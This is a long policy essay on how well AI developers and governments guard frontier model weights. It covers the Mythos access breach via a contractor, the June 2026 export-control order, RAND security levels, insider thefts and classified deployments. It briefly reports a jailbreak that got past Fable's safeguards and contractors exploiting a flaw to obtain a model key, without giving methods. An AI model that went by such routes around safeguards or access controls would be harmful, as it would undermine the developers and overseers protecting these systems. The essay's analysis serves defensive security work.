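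The group seems to have been curious rather than hostile. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group used Mythos for harmless tasks. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access had spread beyond the contractor's systems, and there is no sign that anyone took the weights.

Lindner was right that somebody would get in, but the number of people with access doesn't explain the break-in very well. If 5,000 people had access and each had a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a leak in a year, the chance of a leak on the first day would be about one in 700. A same-day break-in suggests that one route was much weaker than the rest. That route ran through a supplier, so neither a shorter list of customers nor keeping Mythos from the government would have closed it. The leaks also weren't independent, since the theft from Mercor made the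 later intrusion easier.

Lindner also concluded that if a random chat group could get in, China already had. It is sensible for a defender to assume this, but the assumption isn't evidence that China got in.

### The June export-control order

In June the US government applied the same reasoning about users much more forcefully, through export controls on Anthropic's two most capable models. Anthropic had released both on June 9 as versions of one underlying model. It gave Mythos 5 to selected partners and offered Fable 5, which had extra safeguards against misuse for hacking, to the public. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company not to let any foreign national, including those living in the United States, use either version without a licence. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both off for everyone.

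The government never settled on a single public explanation. According to the Reuters story in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick wrote that officials feared military-intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could deploy the models. The Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), says he gave no basis for the restrictions.

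David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave a different reason. He said a trusted partner had found a jailbreak, a way past Fable's safeguards, and that Amodei had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The partner was apparently Amazon, whose chief executive had called senior officials the day before the order, as Nolan reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Officials also suspected that a Chinese-linked group had used the jailbreak, but Nolan reported that their evidence was unclear. Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter with it.

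The explanation closest to Lindner's argument concerns a customer. In early June Anthropic expanded the Mythos programme to about 150 organisations, including SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile carrier. US officials objected to what they believed were the carrier's ties to China, according to WIRED's *The Korean Telecom Giant at the Center of Anthropic’s Mythos Controversy*. SK Telecom denied having such ties. It earned about $1.9 million in China in 2024 and employed seven people there, though its parent group does much more business in the country. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who was about to join OpenAI, said that the official explanation kept changing before officials settled on SK Telecom. He considered the carrier a partner whose defences were worth strengthening, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.

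SK Telecom's access can't fully explain the order, because Anthropic had already cut the carrier off when the White House asked. A person close to the administration told WIRED that the carrier's access and the jailbreak had together convinced officials they couldn't trust Anthropic to guard the model. If so, the order had more to do with who chose the model's users than with any particular user.

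Lutnick's order also treated using a model as receiving the technology. Export law restricts giving technical knowledge to foreigners, even inside the United States. But Doni Bloomfield of Fordham Law School said in The Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM #3* (2026) that the statute's definition of an export doesn't cover services, and that the Commerce Department had itself said in guidance that cloud software isn't an export. The security objection is similar, because foreign customers had no copy of the weights. Only Anthropic's foreign employees might have been close to the weights, and Lutnick restored their access to Mythos on June 26, before the public's.

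Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised *An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* to ask the government to lift the controls. Nearly 150 security leaders had signed it by June 16, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They argued that the order took the best tools away from people who find and fix flaws in software, while attackers kept theirs. They said the behaviour that had alarmed officials was ordinary code review, which other models, including the Chinese model Kimi, could also do. They accepted that the government might regulate models, but wanted it to use scientific tests and public rules, and to give developers time to fix problems. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a bipartisan group of four House members asked Lutnick on June 18 what the factual basis for the order was and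 whether unrestricted models had the same capability.

Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including its smallest, could reproduce the one working attack in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the result matches what the letter's signatories said, and the government published nothing to rebut it. The order looks like a weak way to keep a dangerous ability from rivals. It might have done more against distillation, but no official seems to have given that as the reason.

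On June 26 Lutnick let a named list of organisations and their foreign staff use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He reserved the right to change the list at any time. It included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, as Bove reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). He withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day with a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases.

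Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its future models and to provide staff to work alongside the government's testers. The government therefore ended up with more users than before, even though the dispute was about having too many users. According to the leak formula, this adds some risk, but a small team of testers adds much less than a new group of customers would.

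### Restricting the government while selling to millions

The obvious reply to the case for restriction is that a company can't protect a secret by keeping it from its own government while selling it to everybody else. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described Fable as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If each of a model's 100 million users has a one-in-a-million chance of handing a login to a rival in a given year, the developer should expect about 100 such leaks that year. Two million Pentagon users with the same chance would add two more.

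The reply is correct for distillation and stolen logins, but not for theft of the weights, because the millions of customers don't have them. Suppose 200 people at a company can reach the weights, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking them in a given year. The company's risk is then about 2 per cent a year, however many subscriptions it sells. If it gives the government a copy that 1,000 administrators and contractors can reach, the risk rises to about 11 per cent. That may be too pessimistic, since those 1,000 people would probably share one or two networks. If the copy sits on a single network with a 1 per cent yearly chance of a breach that exposes it, the total risk is only about 3 per cent. The added risk therefore depends on how well the government guards that network.

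This argument is a reason not to give the government copies of the weights, but a weak reason to refuse it hosted access. Refusing outright protects the weights better only if the government insists on running the model itself, as the military does.

A model on limited release is a harder case. If 5,000 people can use it and each has the same one-in-10,000 chance of leaking a login in a given year, adding 1,000 government users raises the yearly risk of at least one leak from 39 to 45 per cent. The developer can close a stolen account once it knows about it, but someone with a model that writes working cyberattacks can do a lot of damage before then. The chat group that got into Mythos Preview on April 7 was still using it two weeks later, when Bloomberg reported the breach.

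## The view that protection matters more than who has access

A third group thinks the developer's own security most needs to change, though people who argue about government access usually take it as given. This group believes the risk of theft depends mainly on how well a developer guards its weights, and much less on how many customers it has or whether the Pentagon is one of them. They also think a state can help guard the weights without getting unrestricted use of the model in return.

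Much of their evidence comes from RAND, a research organisation that has advised the US government since the 1940s. RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, including government security officials and senior staff at AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights. The methods range from cracking a password to an armed break-in. Bribing a cleaner, Andreessen's example, would be one of the cheaper methods, since a USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a computer costs $180.

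### RAND's five security levels

RAND's team sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money they can put into a single operation. It asked experts how likely each class was to succeed with each method of attack, then defined a security level for each class as the protection needed to stop that class.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
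| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading state hacking agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

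The definitions, as quoted in *Closing the AI Security Gap*, are more cautious at the higher levels. A system at SL3 can "likely" stop criminals and insiders, but one at SL5 only "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations. The experts mostly agreed about what weaker attackers can do but disagreed about states, so the estimates behind the upper levels are less certain. The step from SL3 to SL4 is the one that matters for theft by a rival state. Eight of the 38 methods are probably beyond anyone in the first three classes but within reach of a state.

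The most detailed plan for SL5 is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a task force that worked with security staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. Under the plan, the weights sit on a network with no connection to the outside world, in a few sealed-off enclaves, each in a single building. Machines in the enclaves run only code that has passed testing and been cryptographically signed. Nobody enters the most sensitive rooms alone. Staff with the most access go through interviews and intensive monitoring, and accept restrictions on what they do after they leave. The developer vets its hardware suppliers and inspects what they deliver for tampering and counterfeit parts. The chips should also keep the weights encrypted except during the computation itself, which commercial chips cannot yet do to the standard the draft requires.

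A physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave provides much of the protection, because frontier models are so large. Copying two terabytes of weights would take about four and a half hours at a billion bits a second. At a million bits a second, it would take six months, and somebody would probably notice.

The limit does not protect research secrets. A ten-page description of a training method might take up 30 kilobytes, which would pass through the slower connection in a quarter of a second. An engineer could also remember it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen is enough to reveal some of these secrets.

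At SL5, the top of the scale, deciding who has access is part of the protection, because several of the measures restrict access. RAND's list of attack methods includes finding an extra, less secure copy of the data and going through a vendor that has one. A developer that wanted SL5 could give the Pentagon a copy only if the Pentagon guarded it equally well, and the developer couldn't serve the model to the public from a network with no outside connection.

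### Where the leading developers stand

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were at SL3 or just below it. The newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter, according to the Reuters account carried by Daily Sabah. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to Mehta in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*. Earlier in the year, *Closing the AI Security Gap* had put the leading companies at roughly SL3.

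Anthropic doesn't really dispute this. Its ASL-3 security standard covers criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, employees and untargeted state hacking, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). In its August 2026 risk report, the company said the standard did not cover sophisticated insiders or states using new chains of unknown software flaws. It added that no frontier developer could yet stop them, according to a security blogger's reading, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Leaving out sophisticated insiders may partly explain why Rosen places the company below SL3, which is supposed to stop insiders.

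Anthropic's policy once excluded states that target the company specifically from the attackers it committed to guard against. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* quotes the company's justification, which was that it expected testing to confirm that the model didn't add much to these attackers' ability to do harm. That may have been reasonable for earlier models, but it is hard to say the same of Mythos, given its hacking abilities.

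The August report lists ten protections for the weights, including approval by two people before anyone gets access, hourly identity checks for the most powerful accounts and limits on outbound data. Anthropic blacked out its caveats about six of them. Some of the ten go beyond SL3. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, restricting machines to approved programs is an SL4 measure, but SL4 also requires outbound limits to be enforced in hardware, and Anthropic enforces its limit in the network.

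The company expects protecting its weights to get harder, because it keeps adding data centres, some run by providers with weaker security, and attackers' tools are improving faster than its defences. It also argues that every obstacle to distillation makes stealing the weights more attractive by comparison. If so, the campaign against distillation that American officials want would push Chinese spies towards stealing weights, which is more damaging, and the companies would need better protection just to keep the risk from rising.

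Detection is another weakness. Anthropic says that in April, contractors at data-labelling firms used a software flaw to get a key to its models. This was apparently the break-in involving the chat group that reached Mythos Preview. Anthropic closed the route the day it found out and stopped the access within 90 minutes. But The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company found out from an outside tip, after Mythos had been exposed for roughly two weeks. A state's hackers would presumably take more care to avoid being noticed and reported.

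Rosen wants the companies to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their supply chains more strictly and give fewer employees access to sensitive material. She also wants the government to share its expertise and classified threat assessments. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, thought the companies could do far more to protect themselves and "should frankly be required to", according to Mehta. Anthropic replied that defending against states would take more investment and cooperation with the government, while OpenAI said it used many layers of protection, including AI tools, Protothema reports.

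An example with invented numbers shows how these ratings bear on the argument over access. Suppose a rival has a 50 per cent chance of stealing the weights from the developer and, independently, a 3 per cent chance of stealing a second copy from the government. Its chance of getting the model from at least one of them is 1 − 0.5 × 0.97, or 51.5 per cent. Withholding the government's copy lowers this by only 1.5 percentage points. If the developer instead cuts its own risk to 5 per cent and the government keeps its copy, the total falls to about 8 per cent.

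By then, however, the government's copy accounts for more than a third of the remaining risk. Protection matters more than access while the developer's security is poor, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's seems to be against attacks by a state.

### Thefts by insiders

The best-known prosecution is of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. In January 2026, a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Google had hired him in 2019 to work on software for its AI data centres. According to prosecutors, he began copying confidential files in May 2022. He pasted their contents into the notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Meanwhile, a Chinese startup offered him the job of chief technology officer, and he founded another company. Prosecutors said that a colleague scanned his badge at a Google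 office to make it look as though he was at work when he was in China.

Google didn't discover the theft until late 2023. Ding's job gave him legitimate access to the files, so he needed no hacking skills, and the documents he took were too small to exceed any limit on outbound data. The theft also had nothing to do with whether Google supplied its own government.

Earlier cases involved self-driving cars. Anthony Levandowski, who had helped build Google's, pleaded guilty in 2020 to stealing a trade secret before he left for a company that Uber bought. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021. Xiaolang Zhang, an Apple engineer, pleaded guilty in 2022 to stealing secrets from Apple's car project. Agents had arrested him at San José airport in 2018 as he was about to fly to China, where he planned to work for an electric-car maker. No court found in any of these three cases that the defendant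 had taken the weights of a frontier AI model.

No government or company has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen the weights of a leading model. RAND knew of one clear case, and arguably a second, in which such weights leaked permanently. They were Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Meta had given its weights to approved researchers and Mistral had given its model to early customers, and copies spread from there without a break-in. Both leaks fit the argument about extra copies better than the argument about poorly guarded servers.

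The lack of a confirmed state theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public, and skilled intruders often stay hidden for years. The experts also agreed that insiders were a serious risk. But the lack of a confirmed theft doesn't support Andreessen's claim of nightly downloads either, because outsiders can't distinguish an undetected theft from no theft.

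### What isolation costs

Companies could do more to protect their technology. In April 2026, after deciding that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, Anthropic made security its top priority. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off model training and stopped developing most new features. Most teams met the conditions for returning to their previous work by early summer, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to the weights, and set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default. According to the Financial Times, these changes still left it at about SL3.

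SL5 would be far more burdensome. Under the draft standard, engineers couldn't run new code near the weights until it had been tested and signed, which would slow people who are used to trying several ideas a day. Large transfers between enclaves would have to be made on encrypted disks, so Thiergart and colleagues accept that training one model across several sites might become impossible. Rosen told the Financial Times that the restrictions would slow refining models and carry real economic costs, according to UDN's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭大陸駭客入侵風險高*.

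Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, argues that companies won't pay these costs on their own. A theft harms the whole country, but the developer bears only part of the loss, and a company that slows down for security falls behind rivals that don't. Nevo says in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that Google DeepMind's plan for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties called only for SL2, which isn't meant to stop even organised criminals.

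Both Nevo and the task force therefore want to prepare now and impose the full restrictions later. The task force wants a company to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. This is a sensible way to keep costs down, but it relies on the company deciding at least six months before a rival tries hardest to steal its technology. *Closing the AI Security Gap* suggests starting with the riskiest models that companies use only internally, such as versions without safeguards. That seems better, because few customers would notice and the company would learn which measures its researchers can tolerate.

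### What only a state can supply

A company can build walls and hire guards, but only the state can read a foreign intelligence service's messages, tell the company which employees that service is trying to recruit, and arrest the recruiter. Nevo also proposes that the NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command attack the companies' systems every quarter, using unpublished software flaws, break-ins and deception, because commercial testers can't imitate a hostile state. The government also has technology for making chips resistant to tampering, but has been reluctant to share it.

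Background checks are less clear-cut. Thiergart and colleagues designed five tiers of private vetting. They call this system the strongest feasible imitation of government clearances, but leave open whether it would be good enough. Employment law limits what a company may ask. Nevo points to nuclear power as a precedent, because federal rules already provide for screening the staff of privately owned plants. The owners of those plants don't have to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of their reactors.

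It is harder to tell whether the government makes this sort of help conditional on access, since much of it is secret. The public record suggests that some of it depends on being a supplier. In 2023 the NSA put its new AI security centre in the unit that helps defence companies resist Chinese and Russian hackers, according to AP's *National Security Agency is starting an artificial intelligence security center* (2023). A company that refuses to sell to the military might therefore have a weaker claim on the unit's help. The draft SL5 standard lists classified contracts as one way for a developer to get government help with vetting, and a developer that won't take such contracts can't get help that way. Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (August 2026) reported that the White House and AI companies were working on secret safety measures while the companies pitched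 ideas to protect their federal contracts.

However, a developer can supply the government without accepting every lawful use of its models, as Anthropic's Top Secret clearance showed. SC Magazine's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute* reported that in 2024 both companies agreed to let the institute test their models before release. The agreement covered testing and research, not military operations, and the institute promised feedback on safety in return. On this evidence, a developer that wants the state's protection has more to lose by refusing to sell than by selling with limits.

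Giving the government access has not brought the companies much protection so far. By July 2025 every American intelligence agency was making wide use of AI models, usually on servers cut off from the public internet, according to Hindustan Times' *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models*. Seventeen months later the companies were still at about SL3. OpenAI reached its agreement for classified work in the same weeks that the Pentagon cut Anthropic off, but the two have similar ratings. This comparison is weak evidence because it covers only two companies over nine months, and secure buildings take years to plan. Still, anyone who claims that a developer loses protection by withholding access should be able to name some protection that the more cooperative company received.

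Protection is hardest to separate from access when it involves the data centre itself. Nevo doubts that anyone will build a data centre secure enough for SL5 without the government, and proposes that the government own such sites and run them with private partners, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The developer's weights would then sit on government property. Contract limits might still apply, but a developer would have reason to be nervous about keeping its weights on property owned by a government that had threatened to take Claude under the Defense Production Act. RAND's estimates mostly assume a foreign thief, but RAND warns that companies will find it much harder to protect their weights in countries whose intelligence services operate against domestic targets.

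Better chips could ease this problem by keeping the weights unreadable even to whoever owns the machine. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests that such hardware might let developers put models in highly sensitive national security settings where today's protections aren't good enough. The government could then run a model without being able to copy it, and a spy on the government's network wouldn't be able to copy it either.

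### The cryptography findings

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide how to handle knowledge that was itself dangerous. Researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. On December 2 the NSA announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that, together with quantum computing, posed a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The agency said the danger was not yet immediate or widespread, according to WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*.

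OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement on December 5 that they had promptly told the US government about their findings and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and would not publish their methods or the dates of the discoveries. Everyone else got advice to move to newer encryption standards that don't share the weaknesses. At least one allied government knew more, since Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre vouched that the discovery was new and valid.

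The NSA wanted even fewer people involved. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* reports that the agency had asked both companies to pause this research and leave it to tightly defined teams that would coordinate with it. The companies seem to have continued testing, according to AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). Like Karp, who argued that rivals would build things for themselves, they said that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

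The NSA and Anthropic worked together closely even though the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, was still defending its designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. Neither side has said that Anthropic first had to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The government learned what it most needed to know, and nothing in the companies' statement suggests that it had to take a copy of the models to do so. Cooperation was easy here because both sides wanted the details kept quiet. They might not cooperate over a discovery that the NSA wanted to use and Anthropic wanted fixed.

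Keeping the findings among a few people also protects them only if the models are secure from theft. Someone who stole the weights of a model that had found the weaknesses could use it to look for them again. According to UDN, the NSA warned that an adversary that stole these discoveries or made them itself could in theory decrypt large amounts of sensitive Western data. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, but the American and British governments' goal for everyone else is the start of 2031. Moving to the newer standards won't protect the encrypted messages that the NSA says adversaries are already collecting to read later.

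## How well governments keep secrets

Aschenbrenner wants the state to run security for AI, and Nevo wants it to own the most heavily guarded data centres. Both assume that a government can keep secrets better than a company. Andreessen assumed the same when he compared OpenAI unfavourably with the Manhattan Project and its vetting, surveillance and armed guards, but Soviet intelligence still got the design of the bomb from the project.

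### The atomic spies

The US Army ran the Manhattan Project from 1942 and employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of whom didn't know what they were helping to make. At Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where physicists designed the atomic bomb, guards controlled the gates and censors read the mail. At least four people there spied for the Soviet Union.

Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain in 1933, probably did the most damage. He joined the British bomb programme in 1941 and offered to spy for the Soviet Union the same year. British officials already had a report that he was a communist but discounted it. When he went to America with a British team, the US Army accepted Britain's assurances about him. He reached Los Alamos in August 1944, and the following June he gave his courier a description of the plutonium bomb and a sketch showing its dimensions.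 He later passed on early ideas for the hydrogen bomb.

Theodore Hall was 18 when he arrived from Harvard. He decided that an American monopoly on the bomb would be dangerous, and in autumn 1944 he used his leave in New York to find a Soviet contact. He too described implosion, which sets off the bomb by squeezing a ball of plutonium with explosives. Neither man knew about the other, so Soviet intelligence could check their accounts against each other.

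The Soviet Union tested its first bomb, a close copy of the American one, on August 29, 1949. The CIA had estimated that July that the most likely date was mid-1953. In 1951 a congressional committee concluded that spies had saved the Soviet Union at least 18 months, and historians usually say one to two years. The spies couldn't have saved much more time, because the Soviet project was short of uranium for years. Lavrentiy Beria, who oversaw the project, also suspected a trick and made his scientists check what the spies sent. By 1951 those scientists had tested a lighter and more powerful bomb of their own design.

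Four known spies among several thousand people over about two years is a rate of a few per 10,000 per year, higher than the one in 10,000 used in the leak formula's examples. Fuchs and Hall both volunteered, so a security officer looking for debts or blackmail would have found nothing.

But a private company would have needed the same physicists, and there is no reason to think it would have watched them more closely. The guards also did not fail against everyone, since historians have found no German spy inside the project. The Soviet Union had sympathisers among the scientists, but Germany had almost none because many of the scientists were refugees from the Nazis. An AI laboratory's exposure to Chinese spying would likewise depend on whom it employs and what China could offer or threaten them with, as well as on its security measures.

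The state eventually caught Fuchs by breaking Soviet codes, a method no company has. Army codebreakers read old Soviet telegrams that pointed to him, and he confessed in January 1950, more than eight years after he began spying and five months after the Soviet test. The Soviets had already learned about the codebreaking from a linguist in the Army unit. The telegrams also identified Hall, but the government didn't want to reveal them in court, and prosecutors never charged him.

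In 1945 the American government held the atomic bomb's design itself, and there was no private original to protect. A company that supplies an AI model to the Pentagon, however, keeps its own copy of the weights. If the state took over the developer's only copy, as it might under a national project, the technology would be safer if the state protected it better than the developer had. Giving the state an extra copy only adds to the risk of theft, unless the government also helps protect the original.

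### Leaks and break-ins since 2013

Edward Snowden, whose disclosures about the NSA began in June 2013, worked for one of the agency's contractors, Booz Allen Hamilton. The House Intelligence Committee later said he had taken about 1.5 million documents. His work as a systems administrator had given him wide access, because administrators can often reach files they have no reason to read. Administrators of the machines that hold an AI model's weights are in much the same position.

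In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human-resources agency, disclosed that hackers had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people and 5.6 million sets of fingerprints. American officials blamed China. The intruders had used a contractor's login and stayed inside for nearly a year. Applicants for a security clearance list their debts, foreign relatives, drug use and psychiatric treatment, which a foreign intelligence service would like to know before approaching them. Government vetting of AI researchers would probably catch some spies, but it would also put this kind of information about every researcher into a government database.

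The theft of the CIA's hacking tools looks most like a theft of AI model weights. In 2016 an insider copied the tools from the closed network where the agency developed them, and WikiLeaks began publishing them in March 2017. A jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, in 2022. The agency's own review put the loss at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes, and the upper figure equals 17 copies of a two-terabyte model. The reviewers found that staff shared administrator passwords and that nobody monitored what users did on the network. They also admitted that if the thief had given the data to a foreign state instead of publishing it, the CIA might still not have known.

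The CIA has also struggled to work out how it lost secrets, even when it knew it had lost them. China killed or imprisoned more than a dozen of the agency's informants over two years, starting in 2010. In 2017 investigators still disagreed about whether a mole had betrayed the informants or China had hacked the system the CIA used to contact them, according to the New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *China Crippled U.S. Spying by Killing Informants* (2017).

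More recent intrusions suggest that attackers still stay hidden for a long time. In December 2025 American and Canadian agencies warned that China-linked hackers had used malware called Brickstorm to gain long-term access to government bodies and technology firms. At one company they kept access for about 17 months, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese-linked hackers use back door for potential 'sabotage,' US and Canada say*.

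On December 4, 2026, the New York Times reported that hackers linked to China had most likely broken into systems used by the CIA, the FBI and the Agriculture Department, using Artex, an AI hacking tool that a Chinese engineer had released that summer for defensive work. According to IANS's *China-linked hackers likely breached CIA, FBI systems with AI tool*, the CIA network was an unclassified system for analysing public information, which other spy agencies also used, and the FBI network was its national crime database. Khaleej Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) rightly describes both networks as sensitive, but readers could take that to mean the CIA's was classified. Officials did not yet know how serious the breaches were. The Chinese embassy called the accusation a smear.

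Nobody would keep model weights on either system. The report is worrying mainly because it suggests poor basic maintenance. Business Standard's *China-linked hackers likely used AI to breach sensitive FBI, CIA networks* explains that Artex bombards its targets with attacks on known flaws they haven't yet patched, so someone had probably left such flaws open.

### Why the list of failures is misleading

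A list like this makes any institution look bad at keeping secrets. An agency doesn't announce that it has kept a secret for 30 years, so a reader can't tell how many such secrets there are. Inspectors general, congressional committees and a large press corps also look for agencies' failures, while an AI company that loses a research document may have no duty to tell anyone.

Even famous successes at keeping secrets can be incomplete. Nearly 10,000 people worked at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, at its peak. The public learned what they had done only in the 1970s, and Germany never found out in time to protect its messages. But John Cairncross, who worked there in 1942 and 1943, passed decrypted messages to the Soviet Union.

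Agencies also face stronger attackers than most companies. Suppose that state hackers run 100 serious operations a year against an agency, which stops 95 of them, and five against a company, which stops three. The agency suffers more breaches, five to two, even though it stops 95 per cent of attacks and the company stops only 60 per cent. If the company then builds something as valuable as the agency's secrets and attracts 100 operations a year, it should expect 40 breaches. Comparing their security therefore requires knowing how each would do against the same attacker, and that information isn't in the public record.

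RAND's security levels would be a good basis for comparison, but no classified network seems to have a public rating. Even the companies' ratings are rough. According to Khaleej Times, Anthropic said that RAND made the assessments behind the Financial Times report without access to Anthropic's systems.

The same attackers also target both governments and companies, often reaching one through the other. In 2020 Russian hackers hid malicious code in an update from the software firm SolarWinds and used it to get into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. A private security firm discovered the operation. In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to read State Department email, and the department noticed before Microsoft did. According to IANS, the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike said in October 2026 that one China-connected group had used Artex against more than 200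 organisations, including foreign ministries and American chip and defence firms.

The personnel-office hackers and the hackers of December 2026 came in from outside and reached unclassified systems, whereas Snowden and Schulte, who took classified material, were insiders. This pattern has exceptions, such as the infected flash drive that carried malware onto the Pentagon's classified networks in 2008. The malware took more than a year to clean up. Still, someone deciding whether to put a model on a classified network should probably worry less about the government's overall record against hackers than about who administers that network.

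### How a model gets onto a classified network

Claude has been approved for classified work since late 2024, through a partnership with Palantir and Amazon, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Amazon has run a separate cloud for top-secret work since 2014, in data centres with no connection to the public internet. Anthropic trains a version called Claude Gov, which refuses fewer requests than the commercial one, and the weights then have to be moved into the isolated network. The contractor's machines run the model there, and officials and soldiers send it questions through software such as Palantir's.

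Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, said in a court declaration that Anthropic loses all access to Claude once it is on an isolated system run by a contractor, AIChief reports. The company's staff can't log in, and updates need approval from both the government and the cloud provider, according to LLMBase's *Anthropic Claude Sabotage Claims Disputed in Court Filing* (2026). In April 2026, Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that the Pentagon could also test each model before deploying it, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

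Anthropic made these statements to show that it couldn't sabotage the military, but they also mean that it can't guard its own weights on the classified network. If an administrator there started copying Claude onto disks, Anthropic would have no way to notice. It would depend on the contractor or the government to catch the thief and report the theft. This is concerning because the CIA failed to notice its own loss in 2016.

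In January 2025, OpenAI announced that it would work with Microsoft to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. That May, an OpenAI representative arrived with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of the o3 model, according to a passage that van der Weij quotes from Keating's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026). Venado had moved to a classified network earlier that year. Researchers from the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia nuclear weapons laboratories share it for work such as studying how plutonium ages, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025).

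In this case the weights are stored on the government's own machine, although a private contractor manages the laboratory. The table compares the two arrangements with ordinary hosted access. Neither the companies nor the government publishes counts, so the entries are minimums deduced from how each arrangement works.

| Arrangement | Whose computers | Copies of the weights it adds | People it brings within reach of the weights |
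|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access from the developer's servers | The developer's | None | Almost none |
| Claude on Amazon's classified cloud | A contractor's | At least one for each separate network | The contractor's cleared administrators |
| o3 on Venado | The government's | At least one | The laboratory's administrators and the couriers |

The last column leaves out the thousands of officials and scientists who only type questions. They could still leak answers, but a login to an isolated network is useless to a hacker who isn't on that network. Isolation therefore makes distillation and the misuse of stolen accounts much harder than on the commercial service. The main remaining risk is that one of a fairly small group of administrators does what Schulte did.

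Moving weights by briefcase is slow, which accidentally makes the government's copy less valuable to steal. On August 28, 2025, the laboratory announced that o3 was running on Venado, three weeks after OpenAI had released o3's successor, GPT-5. A spy who copied the weights that day would have stolen a model that OpenAI had already replaced. But the delay also leaves the government with an older model, and the benefit disappears if it demands the newest models as soon as they exist.

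Customised models are harder to assess. Poulson's *U.S. Government publicly reactivates pilot for Anthropic's Claude* cites a June 2026 Financial Times report that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers inside the NSA to guide its use of Mythos and adapt models to particular tasks. Each adapted model could be another set of weights to guard. If engineers train one on classified material, a thief may be able to extract some of that material too. The engineers add little to the number of people with access, but they are unusually good targets because they learn things about both the company and the agency that a foreign intelligence service would pay for.

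### Using the model to find the holes

A government's copy of an AI model is something to steal, but it can also make the government harder to steal from. If the model is good at finding flaws in software, an agency can use it to search its own systems before an enemy does.

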